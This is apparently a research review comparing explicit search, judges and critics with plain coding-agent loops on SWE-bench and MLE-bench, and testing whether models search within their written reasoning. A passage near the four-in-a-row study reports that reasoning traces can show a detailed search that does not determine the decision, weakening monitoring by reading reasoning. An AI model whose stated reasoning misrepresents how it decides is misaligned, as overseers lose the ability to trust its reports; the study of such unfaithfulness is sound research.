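With a cutoff of 20 steps, the program can abandon the weaker runs early and finish the best one. With larger budgets, it continues several leading runs in different ways and scores them again, dropping any continuation that scores lower than its starting point. The program therefore scores states the agent has actually reached, before the final result is known. The table gives resolve rates in percent and tokens per task in millions, including the judge's tokens.

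| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Tokens | Qwen 3.6 27B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 58.6 | 3.15 | 64.5 | 0.64 |
| Best judge of finished runs, eight runs | 63.4 | 25.95 | 69.4 | 5.38 |
| CER after 20 steps | 64.8 | 3.96 | 68.6 | 1.89 |
| CER after 60 steps | 67.6 | 9.14 | 71.4 | 5.01 |

With Nemotron, a judgment after 20 steps added 6.2 points and used 26% more tokens. That increase is too small for even a second full run, so extra full runs can't explain the gain. The first steps use few tokens because the history that the agent rereads is still short.

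The case for early judgment over extra attempts is weaker with Qwen, whose runs are much shorter. CER after 20 steps used three times the tokens of a single run. The best judge of finished runs reached 69.2% with four runs, which would use roughly 2.7 million tokens. At that scale, early judgment and extra attempts were about equally useful.

CER's judge also received lessons that the other judges lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol had written them from other tasks in the same benchmark, after seeing which runs passed. Yao and colleagues excluded lessons from the task at hand, but many tasks come from the same few projects. The lessons clearly mattered, because Qwen's score on a sample of 100 tasks fell by 5 to 7 points when the team replaced its own lessons with those from Nemotron's runs. A judge that reads a whole run has at least as much evidence from it as one that reads only its beginning, so some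 of CER's advantage comes from knowing how similar repairs go wrong.

Yao and colleagues explain why early prediction works. They read the runs and found that agents usually corrected small mistakes, for example by opening another file, but rarely gave up a wrong idea about the cause of the bug. An agent that decides early to catch the error in `kernS` may spend the rest of its run improving that patch. An evaluator that detects the wrong idea after 20 steps can end the run before the agent wastes the remaining steps.

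### Advice without extra branches

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) improved single runs without generating alternatives. A critic model with 4 or 8 billion parameters reads the run every 5 or 10 steps, identifies errors such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a general direction in a sentence or two. Gandhi and colleagues trained it to imitate advice from Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions not to propose commands or code. They trained the 4B version further on pairs of better and worse advice.

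Trained critics raised the resolve rates of six agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points, using the best critic for each agent. Each agent makes only one attempt at a task, so the gains can't come from repeated sampling or from selecting among patches. Extra computation doesn't explain all of the gains either. With the 8B critic, Qwen3-Next-80B's resolve rate rose from 20.0% to 25.2%, while its cost per task fell from $0.08 to $0.03 because it needed fewer steps.

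The critic mostly offers hindsight, pointing out what has already gone wrong. Late in a run, it also tells the agent how many steps remain and advises it to submit soon. GLM-4.7-Flash's pass rate rose the most, from 21.6% to 37.6%, but it submitted a patch in only 36.0% of runs without the critic and in 83.4% with it. If only submitted patches could pass, the share of submitted patches that were correct fell from 60% to 45%, so this agent gained by finishing more often, not by writing better patches on average. OpenAI's o3-mini submitted in nearly every run with or without the critic, and its pass rate still rose from 19.0% to 29.4%, which is better evidence that the advice improved the agent's choices.

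Critic quality mattered here too. With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, an untrained 4B critic lowered the resolve rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the fully trained version raised it to 34.8%. The size of the gains warrants some caution because the agents started from low scores, between 3.0% and 21.6%, and because Gandhi and colleagues report the better of two advice schedules for each critic, whereas the plain loop's results involved no such selection.

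### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A comparison between search and a plain loop has to use the same model, including for the evaluator, because an evaluator stronger than the agent can supply the answer. When Gandhi and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 give detailed advice every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from that advice in 23 of 50 tasks. A test of search alone would need to give the plain loop access to the same evaluator, for instance to choose among its finished patches.

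A fair comparison also has to use the same tools and harness. Nemotron 3 Ultra resolved 73.9% of SWE-bench Verified in NVIDIA's tests with the OpenCode harness, and 58.6% in a typical run by Yao and colleagues with mini-SWE-agent. Other settings may have differed, but the 15-point gap is larger than most of the gains from search. Even a new version of the same harness can change the score. Bystroński and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 scored 69.0% with one version of mini-SWE-agent and 72.8% with the next.

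Both programs should then receive the same amount of computation. The number of attempts is a poor measure of this, since an attempt may include many unused candidates and calls to a judge. Wei and colleagues propose reporting the costs of the policy, the evaluator and any verification separately, along with the elapsed time. They estimate the total for one task as

C ≈ 2 P_policy T_policy + 2 P_eval T_eval + C_verify

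Here P is the number of parameters in a model, T is the number of tokens it processes, and C_verify is the compute used by checks such as running tests. A 32-billion-parameter agent that processes a million tokens needs about 6.4 × 10^16 operations. A 70-billion-parameter critic that processes half as many tokens needs 7 × 10^16, which is more than the agent itself. The same methods can rank differently by elapsed time, because independent runs can happen in parallel while a tree search has to wait for one result before choosing the next branch.

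Access to tests matters as much as computation. If the search can run the repository's tests to reject a branch, the plain loop should be able to run them too when choosing among its finished patches. Neither program should have access to the hidden tests before it submits.

With these conditions equal, the plain loop should run as many times as the search budget allows. Researchers can then compare the programs' scores when the final patch is chosen at random, by the shared evaluator, and by a perfect judge. If the search program scores higher with random choice, this suggests it made better decisions during its runs, which may be due to foresight or to feedback on earlier mistakes. If it scores higher only with the perfect judge, the search has produced more varied attempts, and the agent will benefit only if the evaluator can recognise the correct ones.

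## Does explicit search still help the strongest models?

Machine-learning engineering allows a cleaner test of search than bug fixing does, because an agent can measure its own progress. It trains a model and computes a validation score by checking the predictions against data it has set aside. The usual benchmark is MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. A submission earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entries.

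*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) divides the search programs for this benchmark into operators and a search policy. The operators are the requests a program can make to the language model, such as drafting a solution, fixing a crash or improving a version that works. The search policy decides which earlier solution to work on next. With the standard operators, which come from an agent called AIDE, two elaborate policies did little better than greedy search, which always builds on the best solution so far. These were Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search, which keeps a population of solutions and varies the good ones. Changing the operators as well made more difference. The paper reports that its best pairing of policy and operators raised the medal rate on MLE-bench lite, a smaller and easier set of tasks, from 39.6% to 47.7%.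 That figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the policy.

The language model in these programs could not run code. It returned a complete script, and the outer program ran it and reported any errors. A current coding agent looks at the data, runs its own script and fixes it, so it does much of what the outer program used to do.

### Four strategies with the same model and time

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) repeated the comparison with a coding agent inside the search. Every run used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on one A100 graphics processor for 24 hours. The test covered 29 MLE-bench tasks, with three or four runs per task.

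The search branches between whole coding sessions, not single actions. In a session of up to six hours, the agent explores the data, tries out ideas cheaply and makes one full training run. It leaves behind its code, a submission, a validation score and a written account of the design. The next session can start from those files, and the agent then decides whether to refine the design or replace it. The strategies differ only in where each session starts:

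- **Chain** continues from the most recent solution.
- **Greedy** continues from the solution with the best validation score.
- **UCB1** also favours solutions that few sessions have built on.
- **Best-of-N** starts every session from nothing and submits the result with the best validation score.

UCB1 gives each solution *n* the score

R(n) = rank(n) / (N − 1) + 0.75 √(ln(N + 1) / (c(n) + 1))

N is the number of solutions in the tree, and c(n) is the number of sessions that started directly from *n*. The rank runs from 0 for the worst solution to N − 1 for the best, and depends on the best score at *n* or below it. SWE-Search averages the scores below a node, but an average would penalise a good solution for later sessions that failed to improve it. Suppose the tree holds five solutions. The top-ranked one, which two sessions have built on, scores 1 + 0.58 = 1.58. The second-ranked one,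 which none have built on, scores 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75, so the program continues from there.

The table gives results as percentiles, where 65 means the submission beat 65% of human entries. The last row shows a single continuous session without an outer search.

| Method | Submitted solution | Best solution found | Lost in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
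| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Single session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

No pair of the four strategies differed significantly in percentile or medal rate. The largest percentile gap was UCB1's lead of 2.71 points over Best-of-N (95% interval −1.44 to +6.60). Comparing UCB1 with Chain is the closest test of branching itself, because both pass solutions forward but only UCB1 can return to an older one. UCB1 led Chain by 2.20 points (interval −1.71 to +5.92).

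These intervals include zero, but they also include gains that an engineer would want. They could even include a gain like the five points that SWE-Search added to its resolve rates, although the two scales differ. A very large advantage for any strategy is unlikely, at least on these tasks, but a modest one is still possible.

The table also shows that Best-of-N's independent sessions found solutions about as good as those of any other method, but the program then submitted the wrong ones. In the terms used earlier to compare lookahead with extra attempts, Best-of-N had good coverage but lost ground on selection. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the validation scores were not comparable because each session had set aside its own data for checking.

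### One long session instead of a search

In the single session, which Brilliantov and colleagues call Malena, the agent makes every decision, including how many solutions to build and how to divide the 24 hours. Whenever it stops early, the harness reports how much time remains and prompts it to continue.

Malena's medal rate was 59.4%, which was 6.6 to 11.9 points higher than those of the four strategies, and all four differences were statistically significant. Its percentile was also significantly higher than those of Chain and Best-of-N, but its leads of 2.4 points over UCB1 and 3.1 points over Greedy could be due to chance.

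Some of that advantage may come from its tools. Malena could check the remaining time and the state of the hardware, run jobs in the background and keep a register of its submissions, while the six-hour sessions could do none of these. Without the time and hardware checks and the background jobs, Malena's medal rate fell to 50.6% and its percentile to 65.3, about level with the search strategies. The checks seem to have made the difference, because removing only the background jobs did no harm. Adding the same tools to individual six-hour sessions raised the average percentile by only 1.4 points, which was not significant, and Brilliantov and colleagues don't report a full search with them. The safest reading is that one self-directed session did at least as well as the searches.

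More agents didn't help either. On 14 of the harder tasks, three parallel sessions raised the percentile of the best solution found from 69.3 to 71.8, but the submitted solution improved by 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. When the three agents could message each other, the medal rate dropped from 55.7% to 33.3%.

### Comparison with four published harnesses

Brilliantov and colleagues then ran four harnesses built by other teams, with the same models, hardware and time limit. MLEvolve uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search in which the model writes each solution as a script and has no tools. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and sends coding agents to test them. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes a system that saves working states and lets an agent return to them. The fourth, AiScientist, is one agent with tools and a shared record of its work, with no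 search structure. The table gives medal rates on 30 tasks, in percent.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 50.0 | not tested |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 | not tested | 20.0 | 22.2 | not tested |

Malena beat all four harnesses with GLM 5.2, and the differences were statistically significant. With Kimi K3, it tied with Arbor on medals but led by a statistically significant 4.3 percentile points. Arbor was 5.6 points ahead on medals with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but that gap could be chance.

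Arbor is the fairest comparison for testing search, because its workers are also coding agents. MLEvolve differs from Malena in both its search and the tools it gives the model, so its low scores can't be attributed to tree search alone. It was also poor at choosing which solution to submit. With Kimi K3, MLEvolve found a medal-winning solution in 63.3% of runs, close to Malena's 65.6%, but submitted one in only 50.0%.

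The order reverses for Gemma 4 31B, the smallest and weakest model in this comparison. MLEvolve's percentile was 10.5 points higher than Malena's, a difference that chance can't explain. Its mean medal rate was also 4.4 points higher, though that could be chance. Brilliantov and colleagues propose that developers now train strong models inside coding-agent loops, which teaches them to try alternatives and recover from errors, and that a weaker model still needs a program to make it do these things. The results for the DeepSeek V4 models fit this explanation. The preview versions gained almost nothing from being able to run their own code, while the final versions, which had more of this training, gained clearly. But Gemma also has a shorter context window than GLM 5.2 (256,000 tokens against a million), so in a 24-hour session the harness has to summarise its history more often and may lose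 details.

Malena's lead may be smaller than it appears in this test. ScienceFlow's developers report medals on 70.2% of the full benchmark, far above the 24.4% here. The tasks and possibly the model differed, but the gap is large enough that the harness may not have been working at its best. Brilliantov and colleagues fixed bugs in two of the rival systems and tried other settings for three of them, but they still knew their own system better.

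Given equal time with GLM 5.2, Malena used about $12 of model tokens per run and AiScientist used about $2, because Malena resends its whole growing history at every turn. The hardware cost more than the tokens in both cases, at an estimated $24 to $85 per run.

Results were similar on a second benchmark, NatureBench, where the models were less likely to have seen the answers. Each task is to beat a published result from a journal in the Nature family. With GLM 5.2, Malena did so on 21.7% of 40 tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the rates were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%. Each system could check its real score any number of times and keep the best one. MLEvolve checked half as often as Malena in a typical run, which probably lowered its result.

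### What the agent did with its 24 hours

To find out why the outer search added so little, Brilliantov and colleagues examined how the agents' code changed over time on ten of the tasks. They saved Malena's code just before each long job and each submission, and took similar snapshots of the other systems. They used GLM 5.2 to list the techniques in each snapshot under 13 headings, such as feature engineering, model architecture and ensembling (combining the predictions of several models). They then merged different descriptions of the same technique.

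One measure follows the mix of techniques through a run. A technique that first appears at point *f* has this weight at a later point *x*, with both expressed as fractions of the run:

w = 0.5^((x − f) / 0.25)

A technique added a quarter of the way through a run therefore counts fully then, half as much at the midpoint and a quarter as much at the three-quarter mark. By this measure, Malena began with a balanced mix of techniques and moved towards ensembling, choosing between models and adjusting finished predictions. AiScientist shifted in a similar way, but less. MLEvolve's mix hardly changed after the first tenth of a run.

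The other measure is rarity, the share of all runs on a task that did not use a given technique. Malena and MLEvolve used the rarest techniques. On a task about grading eye disease, for example, Malena trained on its own predictions for unlabelled images, both with GLM 5.2 and with Kimi K3. That technique had a rarity of 0.9 on the task, where none of the AiScientist runs, MLEvolve runs or six-hour sessions used it.

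The researchers call this adaptive search because the agent kept trying unusual techniques while moving towards reliable improvements, without an outer program controlling when it switched. In a run on identifying individual whales, the agent settled on a two-stage design within its first 17 snapshots. The design turned each photograph into a list of numbers, then looked for the most similar known whale. The other 63 snapshots all improved that design. At one point the agent wrote that most of the remaining error came from failing to recognise new whales. It considered building a better detector for them, but decided to improve the first stage first.

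A late move to ensembling is weak evidence of search, because an agent has to build several models before it can combine them. An agent that followed a familiar recipe for Kaggle competitions would show the same pattern. Brilliantov and colleagues looked for copied code and flagged none of 924,750 comparisons with real solutions, but an agent can know a recipe without copying anyone's code. A technique's rarity among these runs doesn't show that the agent weighed it against alternatives. GLM 5.2 also did the labelling, including for its own runs.

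A test with different time limits gives more direct evidence of whether the agent took the future into account. The researchers gave the agent, running on a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, nearly identical prompts that set different total time limits. After the same number of hours, the quality of its solutions varied considerably with the limit. This suggests that the agent adjusted its early work to the time it had left, although the scores alone don't show what it did differently.

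The trace analysis does not test whether the agent predicted an experiment's result before running it. An agent that made no predictions and only reacted sensibly to each score would produce much of the same record.

### When broader search does better

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six research agents that all used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each agent ran three times on each of 18 tasks, with 100 experiments per run to improve an existing machine-learning method. To isolate the search strategy, the team replaced each agent's own editor with a single model call that had no tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes the abilities that seem to have made outer search redundant in the work of Brilliantov and colleagues.

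The score is the improvement over the starting method divided by the full range of the task's metric. The AI Scientist v2, an elaborate tree search with a written journal, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, a greedy program that keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, averaged 0.192. AIRA, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, tied for last at 0.132.

The top programs nearly tie overall, but their scores differ widely on individual tasks. On a privacy task, where many small changes helped, Autoresearch scored 0.575 and AIRA 0.011. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, Autoresearch scored 0.003 and The AI Scientist v2 0.113. Zou and colleagues attribute these differences to how common improvements are. If many small edits raise the score, a greedy program finds them quickly. If almost none do, it discards every change that doesn't raise the score immediately, including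 those that might have led to later improvements, while a program with several branches can keep working on them.

Zou and colleagues built a seventh agent to test this explanation. It searches greedily until its score stops improving for a set number of experiments, then starts several branches from the best solutions so far. Its average score of 0.208 was the highest of the seven. They also grouped the tasks by how common improvements were. Autoresearch ranked first where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare, while the new agent ranked in the top two in both groups.

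The explanation is plausible, but the new agent leads by only 0.015, and results on some tasks varied greatly between runs. On one continual-learning task, The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 over three runs with a spread of 0.339, which alone adds an uncertainty of about 0.011 to its overall average. The researchers also sorted the tasks after seeing the results.

In *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, agents that explored more broadly made larger improvements. But in the 2026 experiments, the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its result (0.01). Agents did slightly better when they moved further from the starting code and when they focused on fewer directions, but these correlations were also weak (0.12 and 0.14, respectively).

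Brilliantov and colleagues' medal counts show little sign that the small average differences among their strategies hide a similar split between tasks. UCB1 and Chain had the same medal rate on 24 of the 29 tasks, UCB1 was ahead on three, and Chain was ahead on two. Medals are a coarse measure, though, and some tasks are so easy or so hard that every strategy gets the same result.

### Other parts of the harness

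The closest controlled evidence on bug fixing is about harness development in general, not explicit search specifically. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code CLI, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model throughout. Later releases did not resolve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

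The releases changed tools, prompts, error handling and much else, so this was not a test of search. With 50 tasks, a gain of a few points would also be hard to detect. The harness did affect results from one release to the next. Releases with many new features tended to have higher resolve rates (a correlation of 0.44). Changes to context management, which determines what part of the history the model sees, were among those that most often coincided with a decline.

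To test how much Malena depends on its context, Brilliantov and colleagues cut its window from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten tasks. The harness then had to summarise the history about ten times per run, discarding roughly three quarters of it each time. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but with 40 runs in each group, the difference could be chance. An agent working on a Kaggle task can recover a lot from its saved code and results, which may explain why the drop wasn't larger.

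### Models and tasks without a controlled test

None of these experiments compares explicit search with a plain coding-agent loop on a flagship OpenAI model or any Claude model. Brilliantov and colleagues used only open-weight models. Zou and colleagues used GPT-5.4 but didn't let it run its own code. *MARS* (2026) includes runs of AIDE with two Gemini models in the same environment. AIDE won medals on 15.6% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Because AIDE is a tree search, these figures show the effect of changing the model, not of adding search.

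The controlled comparisons of search strategies here also cover a narrow range of tasks. In all of them, the agent improves a machine-learning program and can measure each attempt. There is no equivalent test of bug fixing in large codebases with a leading model and equal computation, and the partial evidence is mixed. SWE-Replay added almost nothing with Gemini 3 Pro, but the early judging method of Yao and colleagues still helped Nemotron 3 Ultra. There are also no such tests of adding large features, moving a codebase to a new framework, or working on live systems that a program cannot rewind.

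The results from machine learning may not carry over to such work, and it is hard to say in which direction they would change. Without a validation score, it is harder for an outer program to choose between branches and for a single agent to notice that it should abandon its approach. Yao and colleagues found that agents fixing bugs rarely abandoned theirs.

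## Do models search within their own written reasoning?

A reactive loop can contain a small search tree if the model compares several actions in its text before it outputs one. For example, the model can reject the empty string for `kernS` in writing and output only the edit that sets `hit` to False.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAct*, write the policy of such an agent in two stages:

π(z, a | s) = π(z | s) · π(a | s, z)

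Given the history *s*, the model generates some reasoning *z*, then an action *a* that may depend on both. The formula also covers a model whose reasoning doesn't affect its action. If the second factor is the same whatever *z* contains, the model would have taken the same action without writing out a search. Evidence that a model searches in writing must therefore show both that the text compares possible futures and that changing the text changes the action.

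### Search trees from a board game

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for both in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Language models have probably seen much less of this game than of chess, so they can rely less on memory. Psychologists had also already studied how people plan in this game.

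In a tournament of 27 models, each pair played four games. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis used the 14 whose full reasoning text was available, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. These 14 models produced 9,696 reasoning traces.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves the model considered. For example, a model might write about playing at (2,4), with possible replies at (1,3) and (2,2), and about playing at (0,3), with no reply. Its tree would have a breadth of two first moves and a depth of two. As a check, a person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly in 75% of them and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%.

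The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, counting each player's turn as one move. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. The longest line a model wrote therefore usually ended at or before the opponent's first reply. An earlier study estimated that human players search 4 to 6 moves deep, and that depth rises with skill. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because that study inferred depth from people's choices, while this one counted only written moves. A language model may also evaluate later positions without writing them down.

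Models that wrote larger trees won more games, and breadth seemed to matter more than depth. In a regression with both, breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025) and depth did not (p = 0.82). But the regression included only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### Which parts of the tree predict the move?

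The individual moves give a better test. Chen and colleagues compared several rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. Each rule scores a board with a function h(s), which is a weighted count of features such as pairs and threes in a row for each side. The weights are fitted to each language model. The rules differ in how they calculate the value V of a candidate move.

The **full-tree** rule scores the last position in each line and passes the values back, assuming that each side picks its best option:

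- V(s) = h(s) if the written line ends at *s*
- V(s) = the highest V(s′) among the next positions if the model moves next
- V(s) = the lowest V(s′) among them if the opponent moves next

The **myopic** rule ignores everything after the candidate move. If s_i is the board immediately after candidate *i*, then

V(s_i) = h(s_i)

A third rule, the **discount** rule, mixes the two. It gives a weight of γ to the value passed back from later positions and 1 − γ to the board's own score, so γ = 0 is the myopic rule and γ = 1 is the full-tree rule. All of them turn values into probabilities in the same way:

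P(s_i) = e^V(s_i) / Σ_j e^V(s_j)

Suppose a model considers moves A and B. The board scores 2 after A and 1 after B, but the model has also written down the opponent's best replies, which would lower the scores to −3 and 0. The full-tree rule predicts that the model will choose B with 95% probability, because the reply to A is so damaging. The myopic rule predicts that it will choose A with 73% probability. The discount rule's prediction switches from A to B once γ exceeds 0.25.

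The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable data. When the rules predicted different moves and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. For human players, by contrast, a tree-search rule had predicted moves better than a myopic one.

The finding mostly held when the boards were scored with a more general set of features. The myopic rule still fitted every model better, and γ was zero for ten of the 13. For the other three it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, so those models may not ignore their deeper moves entirely.

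Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better fit. A model may be unable to combine values scattered through a long text, or it may rely on rules of thumb such as blocking an obvious threat. It may also have learned that its predictions of distant positions are unreliable. The last explanation is consistent with experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which a world model made more factual errors the further ahead it predicted.

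The full-tree rule may also poorly describe how a model would use a deep line. For example, a model might follow a line only to check whether a move loses outright, without comparing exact values. In tests on simulated moves, the fitting procedure identified the correct rule for 12 of the 13 models, so it would probably have detected a model that followed the full-tree rule. Those tests did not include other ways of using deep lines.

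A myopic choice can still involve some foresight. The scoring function counts the opponent's unfinished lines, so a model that blocks three in a row is responding to a possible future move without simulating it. The models that gave more weight to such threats won more often.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

To find out whether the written reasoning affected the move, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of it and had three models choose again. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the candidate move it discussed and by how many moves ahead it looked. Each of the three models then received the shortened reasoning as if it had written it, and had to answer without reasoning further. The table shows the percentage of turns in which each model's move changed. For every row, the researchers also deleted the paragraphs that announce the final decision. Deleting only those paragraphs changed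 the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

| Deleted text | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Branch, except paragraphs about the first move only | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| Same, with paragraphs about the opponent's reply also restored | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

The written reasoning influenced the move, because deleting the branch for the chosen move changed the decision far more often than deleting another branch. Restoring the paragraphs that discussed only the first move brought back nearly all the original decisions. Also restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's reply made almost no difference.

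The deeper analysis may still have shaped the rest of the reasoning when the model wrote it. A model might examine a three-move sequence and then write that (1,4) looks strong. That conclusion names only the first move, so it would stay in the text after the analysis behind it was removed. The experiment shows only that the model no longer needed the deeper paragraphs once it had the rest.

Even with the whole branch removed, the models repeated their original move in 40% to 68% of turns, so they could evidently reach it from the remaining text or directly from the board. In some of the other turns, the move may have changed only because the text no longer listed it as an option.

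Chen and colleagues take this as a warning to people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning, since a trace can contain a detailed search that does not determine the decision. They cite earlier studies in which models gave plausible explanations that did not match how they had reached their answers. Here the text was partly faithful, because it influenced the choice of move, but the choice depended on much less of it than a reader would assume.

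### More reasoning still won more games

GPT-OSS-120B played in the tournament at medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, it wrote larger trees and won more often. The weights were identical, so the improvement must have come from the extra reasoning.

This is compatible with myopic choice. A model that considers eight first moves instead of four is more likely to include a good one, even if it judges each by the board right after the move. More reasoning can therefore improve coverage, as the term is used for outer search programs, without adding foresight. But the comparison involves one model, and the extra text may also have helped it read the board correctly or notice threats. Under the more general scoring, the weight on deeper moves was 0.44 at medium effort and 0.21 at high effort, so there is no sign that the additional wins came from relying more on deep lines.

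### From a board game to a codebase

A coding agent needs less deep lookahead in its written reasoning than a model playing four-in-a-row. The four-in-a-row model had to choose each move without feedback, and on its next turn it saw only the new board, not its earlier notes. A coding agent can imagine one step, run a test and continue from the real output, and it can usually undo a bad edit. Shallow reasoning with frequent tests may therefore be a sensible way to fix a bug.

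The effect of an edit to SymPy is also much harder to predict than the effect of a move in the game. The game's rules fit in a paragraph, so a careful player can work out any line of play exactly. If models already disregard distant positions in a simple game, the case for ignoring distant outcomes is stronger in a large codebase. However, developers train models heavily on programming and presumably very little on four-in-a-row. People plan more deeply in games they know well, and models might too.

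The 14 models with readable traces are also dated. They are from 2025 or earlier and do not include Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 or any of the closed models that run many current coding agents. The study is good evidence that a model can write out lookahead without using much of it, but weak evidence about how often this happens when a recent model edits software.

### What the records of coding agents show

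Two large studies of current coding agents examine the agents' actions but not their reasoning. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) classified the actions in 143,209 runs from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort in Claude Code from the lowest setting to the highest tested increased the average run from 31.3 actions to 54.4. More than half of the extra actions explored the repository or read files. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

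A higher effort setting therefore leads an agent to collect more information and check more of its work. It might also lead the agent to imagine more outcomes before each action, but Badertdinov and Golubev did not inspect the reasoning, so their records can't confirm this. The number of actions is a poor measure of this planning. At medium effort in a generic harness, GPT-5.4 took 24.4 actions per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. The newer model may have planned better, or it may have fit more work into each command.

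Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured backtracking in about 154,000 runs. At each point they compared the agent's code with patches known to be correct. The distance D is 1 when the code contains none of the changes in a correct patch and 0 when it contains all of them, using whichever correct patch is closest. Backtracking at time *t* is the average over runs of

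D(t) − M(t)

where M(t) is the smallest distance the run has reached so far. If an agent has made three of four necessary changes, D is 0.25. If it then removes two of them, D rises to 0.75 and its backtracking is 0.5.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini's average backtracking peaked at 0.047 and Claude's at 0.014. Both figures are low, partly because the models usually wrote the whole patch in a single edit (77% of runs for Gemini and 70% for Claude). Agents that compare several fixes in their reasoning before editing the code would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the fix is short and obvious or if the model remembers it. Short fixes are a less likely explanation on DeepSWE, where the repairs are much larger and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also did almost no backtracking.

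Gupta and colleagues' harness discouraged long reasoning. They found that a model that reasoned for too long began to make assumptions about the code instead of checking them, and they prompted Claude to make 50 or more tool calls. In their experience, written predictions can do harm when they replace a test the agent could have run.

Stated plans are easier to compare with what an agent does. *From Plan to Action* (2026) evaluates how well programming agents follow a plan in their instructions. They follow it to varying degrees, and when given no plan, they use their own strategy, which partly overlaps with the one in the instructions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) proposes a way to score how fully agents carry out plans they write themselves. An evaluator divides the plan into steps and rates how many the agent completes on a scale from 0 to 3. If the agent openly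 revises its plan, the evaluator uses the new version. The score deliberately excludes the plan's quality and whether the task succeeded.

An agent can score well on such a test without being guided by its plan, because a plan to reproduce the bug, edit the code and run the tests describes what nearly every coding agent does anyway. A plan that names a particular cause or function is more informative. To find out whether the plan matters, researchers would have to change it and see whether the actions change. For the `kernS` bug, they could delete the sentence that rejects the empty string and check whether the model now chooses that edit. They could also compare the test results a model predicts in its reasoning with the real ones. Neither of the two large studies includes such a test, and the snapshots of machine-learning agents' code that Brilliantov and colleagues analysed record what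 the agents did but not what they expected.

### Learning to search from success and failure

Developers can train a model to search by rewarding it only for the final result. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for a very small network in an artificial task. The agent starts at the root of a tree it cannot see. Every node has either *k* children or none, and one of the childless nodes is the goal. At each step the agent learns only which node it is on and whether that node is a junction, a dead end or the goal. It can move to a child or back to the parent. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the attempt ends if it makes an illegal move, such as entering a branch it has already tried.

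The network has two attention heads, components that look up information in the agent's history. One finds the branches the agent has already tried from the current node and lowers their scores. The other reads the type of node, favouring a move down at a junction and a move back at a dead end. With three children per node and weights invented for this example, the scores could be:

| Situation | Untried branch | Tried branch | Back to parent |
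|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, two branches tried | 2 | −28 | −6 |
| Junction, all three tried | none left | −18 | −6 |
| Dead end | −2 | none | 6 |

The agent almost always takes the move with the highest score, so it enters the remaining branch at the first junction and goes back in the other two situations. This is depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before returning to try the next.

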